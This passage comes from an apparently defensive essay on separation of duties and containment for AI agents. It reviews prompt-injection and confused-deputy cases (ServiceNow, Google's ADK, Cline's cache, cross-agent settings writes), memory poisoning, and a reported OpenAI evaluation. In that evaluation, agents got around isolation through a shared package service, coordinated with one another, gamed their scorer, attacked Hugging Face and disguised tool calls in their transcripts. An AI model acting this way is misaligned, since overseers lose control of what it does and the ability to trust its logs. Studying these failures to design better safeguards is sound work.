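The 7.7% comes partly from a model of the sandbox, which predicted what the real one would do. Jing also ran 94 of the bypass attempts against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6%. One of these was a real escape, in which the agent was able to delete a file outside its folder because the file was on a different disk volume. None of the five was among the five that the model had predicted, so the similar rates are less reassuring than they look. A better test compared the same attempts with the real sandbox on and off. In 45 of 88 pairs, the attempt ran without the sandbox and failed with it, and the reverse never happened. This is good evidence that the sandbox has a large effect, even if 7.7% is the wrong figure.

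When the gate requires approval for an action, Jing counts the action as permitted, assuming the agent might give that approval itself. By this count, the final version still wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations. The rate might be lower in use if a careful human approver refused some of them.

The system refused requests in only 87.5% of the fault cases. One programming error also made two kinds of request fail every time, and the system recorded each failure as a refusal, which made its security look stricter in the totals.

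The log also had a fault, losing 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. A lock that lets one process write at a time eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. An accounts department would consider a log missing a tenth of its entries useless as evidence, and nothing in such a log shows that entries are missing.

One researcher designed both the system and the attacks, and produced all these results on one computer and one operating system. The work is a preprint and excludes collusion between agents. The comparisons between neighbouring versions are more dependable than the absolute rates, because the last two steps in the table each change one thing and use the same cases. The number of attacks that would succeed elsewhere depends on the attackers and the local rules.

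### Models that were only told to seek approval

Jing also tested whether an instruction could replace the gate. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra received the same prompt to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations and 94.7% of bypass attempts.

The same counting rule applies to these numbers, so a model that asked for approval, as the prompt told it to, counts as having permitted the action. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never refused anything, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all cases. The figures therefore show how little the instruction achieves in a system where nobody except the agent answers the request, not how often the models ignored it.

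The models' inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Even with the setting that should make outputs most repeatable, they gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. An attacker whose request fails may only need to submit it again. A gate made of fixed rules always gives the same answer for the same action and records.

### Testing the gate without the model

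Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a design that takes the separation further. The process that runs the language model has no access to files, the network or a shell, and can only send proposals to a second process. The second process has all the tools and no model that plans. Before it runs a proposal, a validator checks it in up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules allow or deny actions whose type and target settle the matter.
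2. A set of known patterns and a small trained classifier look for disguised attacks, and either can block the action.
3. A language model other than the agent's judges unclear cases, up to 100 a day by default.
4. A person decides whatever remains.

An error at any stage blocks the action. The daily limit addresses an attack in which the agent submits many unclear requests to exhaust the third stage, so the first two stages have to be safe without the third.

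Fokou tests the system by leaving out the agent's model and sending hostile tool calls straight to the validator. This is a sensible way to measure containment because the result doesn't depend on how well current models resist persuasion. With default settings, the validator blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) and no legitimate actions. With its strictest settings, it blocked all the attacks. Fokou's claim that a fully compromised agent "cannot cause any harmful effect" is too strong for the default settings, because three attacks got through and a real attacker could keep looking for more.

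The design also saves the old state of a file or database before changing it, so that a person can reverse a harmful action. Fokou acknowledges that a saved state can't recall a sent email. It can't recall a payment either, so the accounts-payable gate has to stop a bad payment before it goes out.

### GitHub's separate writing job

GitHub now offers Agentic Workflows, a product built on this kind of separation, in which agents do routine work on code, such as sorting bug reports and proposing fixes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it legitimately has.

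The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it. To open an issue, it submits a structured request with a title and a body, and the system stores the request. After the agent has stopped, ordinary code checks whether the workflow's author allowed this type of request and how many the agent made. It also removes secrets and unwanted web addresses from the text. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a separate job with permission to write issues then opens the issue, and the default limit is one issue per run.

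The agent doesn't hold the keys to outside services either. A separate program holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's calls to the model. This prevents the agent from copying the key, but GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the program doesn't check which code in the agent's container is calling. Hostile code there can use the model without seeing the key. A component that holds a credential therefore also has to limit what its callers can do.

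Before the writing job runs, a second AI agent checks the first agent's output for leaked secrets and malicious code. It has no permission to write, and sees only the stored requests, the proposed code changes and the original instructions. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops before anything reaches GitHub. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, and an attacker who controls the first agent could try to mislead it with text in the proposed changes. The limits on type and number don't have this weakness, because code applies them.

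This design would not automatically have prevented the 2025 leak. If a workflow can read private repositories and post in a public one, a pull request that mentions the owner's salary is correctly formed. A filter that looks for passwords and keys could easily miss a salary. *Under the hood* announced further controls based on whether a repository is public or private, which would address this problem directly.

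How much a person reviews also depends on the configuration. The recommended setting for code changes opens a pull request for human review, but workflow authors can configure some outputs to publish text without review. An experimental output merges pull requests once they pass certain policy checks. GitHub also lets authors give a workflow direct write permission, which it treats as a separate trust boundary.

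### Chrome's checker and its lists of sites

An agent in a web browser can't easily save its actions for later, because each click changes what it sees next. Google's Chrome therefore checks them one at a time. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planner that reads web pages and can be deceived by them. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto any proposed action after comparing it with the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content.

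A bank could do something similar by giving the checker the customer's instruction and the payment form but not the letter that persuaded the maker. Withholding such material keeps a deception away from the second party, but it also leaves the critic with less information. If the metadata omits the text of an outgoing message, the critic can't check whether the message contains private data. Including the text lets a compromised planner put words aimed at the critic in the message. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic *directly*, which is about as much as the design supports.

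Chrome also limits where the agent can read and act. For each task, a gating function that is never exposed to web content approves two lists of origins (roughly, websites). The agent may read origins on the first list, and read, click and type on those on the second. If the task is to order the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site might be read-only and the supermarket writable. An instruction hidden in the recipe could then make the agent add the wrong items to the shopping basket, but couldn't make it open the user's webmail, which is on neither list.

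In the first release, Chrome tracked only the writable list. Parker says Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected people's tasks before adding the rest. The post gives no attack success rate for the critic or the lists.

Some actions need the user's consent. Code checks the address against a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent visits one. Chrome also asks before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases and messages, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", since the browser first has to recognise that a click completes a purchase. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a product announcement, says more firmly that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action, a difference that matters to a company relying on the pause.

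### Separating writing from running in L3M

*L3M* applies one rule throughout: whoever writes something may not also authorise it. The rule is modelled on a computer memory protection that lets a region be writable or executable but never both. This rule is why humans must approve build recipes and why building a program is kept separate from running it.

In L3M, an agent may act without review if the system can undo the action, or if a person limited the action's reach in advance, for instance by naming the sites the agent may fetch from. Any other action goes to a reviewer, a second model without tools. The agent can accept the reviewer's objection, choose a safer method or defend its request. If they still disagree after another round, a person decides.

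In a test on 37 programming tasks, the reviewer handled every shell command, about a quarter of all tool calls. Only 2.4% of the reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. Review added about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens per attempt, and did not significantly change how many tasks the agent completed. The test measured ordinary work, so it shows that the overhead of this kind of review is manageable but not that the review stops attacks. The paper treats the reviewer as an extra defence and relies on enforced permissions for the actual boundary. The agent writes the reason that the reviewer sees, and may leave out where a value came from.

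Restricting L3M's permissions lowered its solve rate more than the review did. With a shell and no review, L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks within three attempts. With only the tools that need no review, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% with its permission checks switched off, though part of its lead is because L3M is new and untuned.

### What people do when asked to approve

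In most of these designs, a person gives the final approval, and people get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

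A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that in a comparison by Anthropic, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over time. These details are second-hand, and Anthropic used the comparison to justify replacing manual review with its own classifier. A person with something at stake may also check more carefully than a tester. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that a human approver will catch most bad requests mixed in with dozens of good ones.

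Hyrax also relays that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, against 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't show that they detect attacks, since they may reject a plan because it is poor. If they do read plans, it makes sense to ask them rarely and about something they can understand. L3M shows its user the effect of a disputed action, so that they don't have to decode a command. *PARALLAX* limits how often it asks, so that an attacker can't wear the user down with harmless requests, and it treats five minutes of silence as a refusal.

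Bank checkers also get tired, and a second signature on the four-hundredth form of the day may add little protection. Their approval is more reliable when they can compare the form with independent evidence. An approval screen for an agent should therefore take its facts from the company's records wherever it can. If it shows the reader agent's summary of the email, a compromised reader agent can write the text that the employee relies on.

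### A change of bank details

In the accounts-payable example, only an employee can change a supplier's bank details. Suppose that an email in the name of supplier 217 gives a new account number. The request passes through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** The reader reports the supplier number and the document type "notice of changed bank details". Code creates a request containing the current account on file and a link to the email. The planner never sees the new number.
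2. **Decision.** The gate checks that supplier 217 exists and has no other change pending. It never allows a change of details by itself, so it sends every valid request to an employee and stops payments to the supplier in the meantime.
3. **Approval.** The employee telephones the supplier on the number already on file and asks for the new account number without reading it out first. If the answer matches the email, the employee enters it. A second employee approves a record that names the supplier, the old account and the new one.
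4. **Execution.** A program with the credential for the supplier file checks that the old account is still the one on file. It marks the approval as used and makes the change. The correspondence writer sends a set message to the supplier's old address.
5. **Record.** The gate and the program log the request, the call, both employees' names and both account numbers.

The telephone call protects against a deceived agent. The second employee is needed because a dishonest colleague could otherwise invent the call and enter their own account. If the attacker emails a different account number after the call, the existing approval doesn't cover it, because that approval specifies the first number.

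The company can also keep the change reversible for longer by holding payments to the new account for, say, three working days after the message goes out. If the real supplier objects in that time, an employee restores the old number before the company sends any money to the new account.

A compromised reader can still request changes for all 400 suppliers. None of the requests changes an account, but each one stops payments to a supplier and requires an employee to make a phone call. By the fortieth call, the employee may be tempted to skip one. If the company normally receives three such notices a week, the gate can accept five a week and raise an alarm at the sixth. An attack then stops payments to at most five suppliers, and leads to as many calls, before someone investigates.

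If the attacker also controls the supplier's telephone line and the old email address, the change goes through. The payment gate still requires a delivered and unpaid order, so the loss before someone notices is limited to what the company owes supplier 217.

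## How separated agents regain combined authority

The agents in the accounts-payable design have separate authorities, but they work for the same company. Over time they are likely to call one another, read the same files and log in with the same accounts. Each of these links can restore a combination of authorities that the company had ruled out. In most of the documented cases, each component's permissions looked reasonable on their own.

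### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone with less authority gets it to use its own authority on their behalf. The accounts-payable reader can't release a payment itself. But if it can send requests to the payment writer, and the writer acts on any request from another company agent, an attacker who controls the reader can get the writer to release a payment.

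Now Assist, the agent system of the business software firm ServiceNow, lets an agent that can't finish a task recruit another that can. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had found a way to exploit this. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, created a user who could file support tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in the description of one of that user's tickets. An administrator then had an agent categorise the ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, but it recruited a second agent with permission to edit records, which copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed records out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

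By default, ServiceNow agents published to the same channel join one team and can discover each other, often without the customer realising it. They also run by default with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, even while acting on text that someone else wrote. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and it clarified its documentation.

Costello recommends putting agents in separate teams, each limited to one task, and having a person confirm every use of a tool that edits records or sends email. Separate teams are probably more dependable, because people asked to approve dozens of actions tend to stop checking each one. The sign of this attack is the use of tools that the task doesn't call for, such as copying one ticket during a request to categorise another. AppOmni sells a product that looks for such mismatches, but a company can also check its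 own logs.

### An agent with a collaborator's account

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a confused deputy in the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents. A triage agent read pull requests from anyone and could add comments and labels. More powerful agents started only when a trusted contributor posted a certain command as a comment. Ordinary code checked who had posted the command, but Google had given the triage agent's account collaborator status, which was enough to pass. If an outsider used a pull request to get the triage agent to post the command, the check would accept it and start a more powerful agent with the outsider's instructions.

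The flaw was in a production repository, but Lisichkin demonstrated the attack in a replica. His employer, Pillar Security, calls the attack the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system, though AppOmni had already published a similar finding.

Google soon added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues from the public, and the other wrote code fixes when a collaborator asked. The second agent's environment contained a long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud project. A filter restricted that agent's shell commands to two programs, but one of them can launch other programs.

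Google removed the affected workflows and confirmed a fix in July 2026. It judged the impact to be limited because a maintainer still had to merge any change, and the code then went through a further internal review. Lisichkin credits these independent steps with protecting the repository.

He recommends giving each agent its own narrow identity instead of a user account. A privileged job should also require authorisation that an injection can't forge. If only people may start the job, the gate can keep a list of their accounts and raise an alarm when any other account posts the command.

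### Circular approval

The first attack on Google's repository could also have produced a false record of approval. Using the token available to the more powerful agent, an attacker could edit a maintainer's comment to look like a request for an automated review, then post a favourable review from the automated account. A maintainer deciding whether to merge would see a request and an approval from different parties, although the attacker had written both.

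An agent can in effect approve its own request without forging anything. Suppose the payment writer asks the correspondence writer whether supplier 217 has confirmed an amount. The correspondence writer checks the "confirmed" field in the payment record, but the payment writer fills in that field. The log shows two agents, although the confirmation came only from the payment writer.

A ban on approving one's own requests doesn't prevent this. Nor does it prevent two agents from approving each other's payments, since every payment then has a separate requester and approver. One repair is to give each party a rank $r$ and have the gate accept an approval only if

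$$r(\text{approver}) > r(\text{requester}).$$

A circle is then impossible, because some party would have to outrank itself. The approver's evidence needs a similar restriction, since even a high-ranking approver adds little by relying on the requester's record. In the example, the confirmation should come from the supplier's reply or a delivery record that the payment writer can't edit. A company can look for circles by tracing a sample of approvals back to their evidence and checking who could have written it.

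### Shared settings, caches and services

Agents can also regain authority without exchanging messages. Coding agents have settings files that determine, among other things, which commands they may run without asking. Willison (2025) notes that sensibly designed agents can no longer change their own settings. But many developers use two agents on the same project, and Johann Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red, September 2025) showed that a compromised GitHub Copilot could write to Claude Code's settings. Claude Code would then run the attacker's code the next time the developer used it, and could change Copilot's settings too.

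Microsoft, which owns GitHub, didn't consider the demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (2026) later repeated the technique and argues that it still works even as agents get better at protecting themselves. Each vendor protects its own agent's settings, but the weakness comes from running both agents in one place. Rehberger recommends preventing agents from accessing each other's settings and having them ask before they write to any hidden file or folder. The warning sign is a settings file change that no person made.

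Shared storage contributed to a compromise at Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025, its developers added an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues, which anyone could file. The agent could run shell commands, but it could only read the code and write to issues. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the agent also shared a cache with the job that published nightly releases. A cache stores files so later jobs don't have to download them again. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could replace cached files, and the release job would then run them with access to Cline's publishing credentials. Willison (2026) adds that both jobs stored their software dependencies under the same cache key.

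Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. That version stayed up for about eight hours. Khan writes in *Clinejection* that the flaw could have let an attacker send malware to millions of developers.

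Cline restored the boundary by removing caches from every job that handles publishing credentials. It also stopped using long-lived tokens for this registry. Staff now test that old credentials no longer work, because the management page had shown no active tokens while the exposed one still worked. The agent's list of permissions would not have revealed the original problem, because any GitHub job can use the repository's cache even if its instructions never mention one. A company therefore has to list every store that a less trusted job can write to and a more trusted job reads.

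### OpenAI's message board

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) examines a larger failure of isolation, which involved no outside attacker. It happened in July 2026, during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they all installed software from the same internal package repository, which wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. Agents found that the permissions needed to install packages also let them leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

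Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR found that together the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. One agent also recovered 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access and shared them, according to OpenAI's timeline.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided not to stop the evaluation. By 8 July, OpenAI had removed the board, rebuilt the package service, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access. That same day, an agent set up another board through requests that needed no login, because agents could still write to a shared service.

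OpenAI plans stronger network and access protections, confined execution, regular automated security tests and better monitoring, according to its technical report. The isolation tests need to cover supporting services as well as the agents' sandboxes.

METR's numbers are approximate because three investigators had six days at OpenAI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its tool calls, so the record showed a different command from the one it ran. An agent's own transcript is therefore poor evidence that it stayed isolated.

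### What sub-agents inherit

An agent often creates or calls another agent to do part of a task. If the second agent runs with the user's privileges, as in ServiceNow's default, it can have a lot of authority for a small task. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief of the software company Immuta, argues that a sub-agent should receive only the access its task needs, and only until the task ends. A log that names only a shared service account is a sign that a company has lost track of its delegations because, as Scott warns, no one can tell from it who authorised an action.

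*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a called agent should never work under looser restrictions than its caller. It can use only the tools and memory its caller can use, its budget can't exceed the caller's, and it inherits any requirement for human approval. If an audit agent needs approval to record a large exception, it can't avoid the requirement by asking a specialist agent to record it.

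These limits apply to authority passing down the chain, but false information can also pass back up. Shi and colleagues warn that a faulty answer can cascade from one agent to the next.

### Narrowing authority at each delegation

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a formal version of narrowing and combines it with a record of past actions. A gate outside the model tracks the session's authority as a scope $S = (R, A, D, X)$:

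- $R$ is the set of resources an agent may use.
- $A$ is the set of permitted action types, such as reading or sending.
- $D$ is the set of permitted data classifications.
- $X$ is the set of pairs of action types that may not occur in the same session.

When one agent delegates to another, the gate combines the caller's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{caller}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{caller}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

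When one agent calls another, a system can give the called agent only the permissions that appear in both agents' scopes and apply every prohibition that appears in either. For example, if a planner that may read orders and the ledger calls an agent whose role is to read and edit orders, the called agent may only read orders.

Each session also has a budget for potential damage, irreversible actions, computing cost and the number of delegations. A sub-agent starts with whatever the chain above it has already used up. For each agent $p_i$ in the chain, let $BR(p_i)$ be the resources that are within its scope and whose damage score fits the remaining budget. Muruaga proves that

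$$BR(p_i) \subseteq BR(p_{i-1}).$$

An intersection can't add a resource and the remaining budget can't grow, so compromising a sub-agent never gives access to more resources than compromising its caller would. The proof assumes that the gate tracks spending down the whole chain and scores each resource consistently. Authority doesn't have to shrink along the chain, so if every role is broad, the last of eight agents can have as much access as the first.

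The theorem is also limited to a single chain, but real delegations often branch. Suppose a planner has €10,000 left to spend and creates five sub-agents. If each inherits the same €10,000 limit, every chain satisfies the theorem, but the five can spend €50,000 between them. Preventing this requires one running total of spending across all five.

Narrowing could have stopped the ServiceNow attack if the gate had treated the categorising agent as the caller, because the agent that edited records would then have had no permission to edit. But a separate component, the orchestrator, finds the editing agent. If the gate treats the orchestrator as the caller, the editing agent may inherit the administrator's authority instead. In the Google case, the triage agent only posted a comment, which started a new job. A gate would detect no delegation there unless it treated the comment as one.

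### Forbidden pairs within a session

Before each action, Muruaga's gate compares the action's type with the types of all earlier actions in the session. If $X$ contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside", an agent that has done one may not do the other. The gate can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a secret, writing it to an ordinary file and sending the file to a colleague, even when no two of the steps form a forbidden pair.

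Muruaga's second theorem states that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, on these assumptions:

- Every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types.
- $X$ contains such a pair for every forbidden outcome.
- The gate checks actions one at a time, so that two agents can't each complete half of a pair simultaneously.
- $X$ doesn't change during the session.

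The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. If $X$ contains the necessary pair, the gate blocks whichever action would complete the pair. Writing a complete list of pairs is harder. In one test, removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

The rule is also awkward for accounts payable. The record covers the whole session, so if "read supplier email" and "release payment" are a forbidden pair, the gate blocks payment of any invoice that an agent read in the same session. Whoever starts the session can lift this restriction by declaring in advance that the task needs both actions, but the theorem then no longer guarantees protection against misuse of that pair.

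### Results and remaining attacks

Muruaga tested the gate directly on the attacker's tool calls, so the test did not depend on whether a model resisted persuasion. InjecAgent, a public set of injection tests, supplies transcripts in which the agent is about to make the attacker's call. In AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one.

| Test | Type of attack | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
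|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Altering records or plans | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 60.4% comes from single actions within the agent's permissions, such as paying a false invoice. Muruaga leaves it to other controls to check amounts and recipients. In AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded despite the gate. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event, and the other four exploited a pair missing from $X$.

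With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gate reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when nobody did. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the drops were 10.0 and 18.8 points.

The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the evidence for forbidden pairs. It comes from 99 delegation scenarios that Muruaga designed, all of which produced the expected result, while the AgentDojo and InjecAgent attacks target a single agent. No independent team has attacked the system, and no proof-checking program has verified the theorems.

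Muruaga also tried 24 attacks designed with full knowledge of the gate, and the gate blocked 23. The one that succeeded read data in one session and sent it in another. The gate starts each session with an empty record, and Muruaga's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who work across sessions.

### Attacks that wait for another session

In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study attacks in which hostile content enters an agent's conversation history, memory or saved skills during one request and causes harm during a later, innocent one. A defence that inspects only what the agent reads for the later request may find nothing, because that request brings in no new hostile text.

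The benchmark tested seven models on 1,896 cases. Some models that mostly resisted attacks within a single request were still vulnerable when the malicious content was stored and read later. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, failed in more than half the cases for each of the three kinds of attack. False information stored for later use was the most dangerous kind overall. Most of the tests used simulated tools without a real service's access controls, so they measure how often an attack fools a model, and good access controls could still block the resulting action.

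A company with human staff closes this gap with history-based separation, which keeps a record with each invoice after a clerk logs off. Muruaga's rule is closer to dynamic separation. Making his record permanent wouldn't work, because an agent that had once read a supplier's email could never release a payment again. History-based separation avoids this by tracking the steps on each invoice separately.

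Counting steps on each invoice isn't enough for agents either, if hostile text can move from one to another through a shared store.

### A note that becomes policy

Suppose the accounts-payable agents share a memory for notes about suppliers. Some bills, such as electricity, have no purchase order, so the company has weakened its gate by letting the payment agent mark them as exempt from order matching.

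On Monday, an email from supplier 217 compromises the reader agent, which saves the note "Company policy: bills from supplier 217 need no purchase order" to the shared memory. On Thursday, an employee asks the payment agent to pay the week's bills. The payment agent finds the note among genuine ones in the memory and marks a €100,000 bill from supplier 217 as exempt. The gate releases the money for goods that nobody ordered. The note remains in the memory, so ten such bills would cost €1 million.

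| Rule | Does it stop the payment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static separation | No | Different agents read email and release payments |
| Forbidden pairs within a session | No | The two actions happen in different sessions |
| History-based separation by agent and invoice | No | The reader never handles the invoice that the company pays |
| Narrowing at each delegation | No | The reader delegates nothing to the payment agent |
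| Biba's low-water-mark rule | Yes | Reading an untrusted note removes the authority to pay |
| Exemptions from a register that only employees edit | Yes | The gate ignores both the note and the payment agent's opinion |

The low-water-mark rule works only if the memory program itself gives each note the trust level of the least trusted material the note's author had read. If agents labeled their own notes, a compromised reader would label its note as trusted. The rule can also block legitimate payments, because one untrusted note in the search results stops the payment agent from paying anything for the rest of the session.

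The register of exemptions is simpler. The gate looks up supplier 217, finds no exemption and refuses the payment, even if the payment agent relies on the note. The company can also move the reader's notes into a store that the payment agent can't open. The reader can still use them to look up, for example, where a supplier prints the order number. It needs a separate set of notes for each supplier, because otherwise an email from supplier 217 could affect how it reads the invoices of the other 399.

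## Whether two AI agents count as independent parties

A company can close all these links and still have two agents that fail together. If the planner and an agent that checks its payments run on the same model, they resemble one clerk with two logins. A bank would not accept both signatures from one clerk, because a second signature is useful only under certain assumptions about the people who sign:

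- They have separate interests, so the checker gains nothing from the maker's fraud without a share of the money.
- Proposing a fraud to a colleague is risky, because the colleague may report it.
- Each is personally liable, and can lose a job or go to prison.
- They judge differently, so one may notice what the other overlooks.

If an outsider deceives two honest people, only different judgement helps.

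### When people collude

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their employers. About half involved accomplices.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

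ACFE thinks accomplices cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. That is plausible, since a clerk who enters false invoices and a colleague who approves them can defeat maker-checker. But the survey can't isolate this effect, because a large fraud may need more people for other reasons, such as moving stolen goods. Many accomplices also work outside the organisation. Other employees made up 48% of accomplices and vendors 29%, and a clerk working with a vendor may still have to get the invoice past an honest approver.

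ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and counted only completed investigations that had identified the culprit with reasonable certainty. Its data therefore underrepresent small frauds and exclude undetected ones.

The survey also leaves out frauds that never happened. Suppose 100 clerks would steal if they could, but each needs a partner, and 90 give up because they can't find one. The survey could include only the other ten, and all ten would be cases of collusion. So a high share of collusion among known frauds is compatible with separation of duties preventing most fraud. The figures do show that collusion is common and expensive enough that a company can't treat a second signature as a guarantee.

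They also give a clerk some reason to hesitate before recruiting a colleague. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. A fraudster's overall chance of punishment is lower, because these percentages leave out everyone who was never caught.

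### What agents have to lose

Two instances of one model have no separate interests to set against each other. Neither has a salary to protect or a use for stolen money. A company can give them opposing tasks by telling one agent to pay suppliers promptly and the other to look for reasons to refuse, but this opposition ends if a prompt injection gives either agent different instructions.

An agent also risks nothing by asking another agent to break a rule. If the second agent refuses, the attacker can reword the request and try again. Agents can work together without an outside attacker, as the message board in OpenAI's July evaluation showed.

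Ordinary code can restore some of the attacker's risk. When a checking agent refuses a payment, the gate can end the session that requested it, set the email aside and alert an employee. The attacker then gets only one attempt per email, and that attempt may expose the attack. However, a mistaken refusal also interrupts legitimate work.

Liability is harder to reproduce with AI agents. A company can limit further damage by revoking an agent's access, but there is little reason to expect the threat of revocation to deter the agent. The people who deploy the agents and approve their actions remain liable.

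That leaves different judgement, which researchers can measure.

### Shared mistakes between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed.

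The researchers then used some models' answers to grade the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A checking agent may likewise approve mistakes it shares with the agent it checks.

The 60% figure concerns which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. A company that relies on two checkers needs to know how often both are wrong at once. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same items.

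Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven model families. They judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With $k$ models and an average correlation $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

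$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Using models from different companies didn't prevent the correlation. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, which supports the idea that people's judgement differs more. The estimate probably overstates how independent people are in a real office, because it comes from labels drawn at random from a large pool of annotators, whereas two clerks may have had the same training and manager.

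Newer models appear to share at least as many of their mistakes as older ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation estimate is rough because there were so few errors to compare (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68).

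Among the six leading models in the study, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between the leading models and five small models that anyone can download. Capability seems to matter more than which company made the model, although the study doesn't establish why.

None of these experiments measured how well models detect attacks. The correlation for hostile emails could be higher or lower, and an attacker who revises an email until both models accept it would raise the correlation.

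### Two checkers that each miss 10%

Let $p$ be the share of bad requests that each checker misses, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

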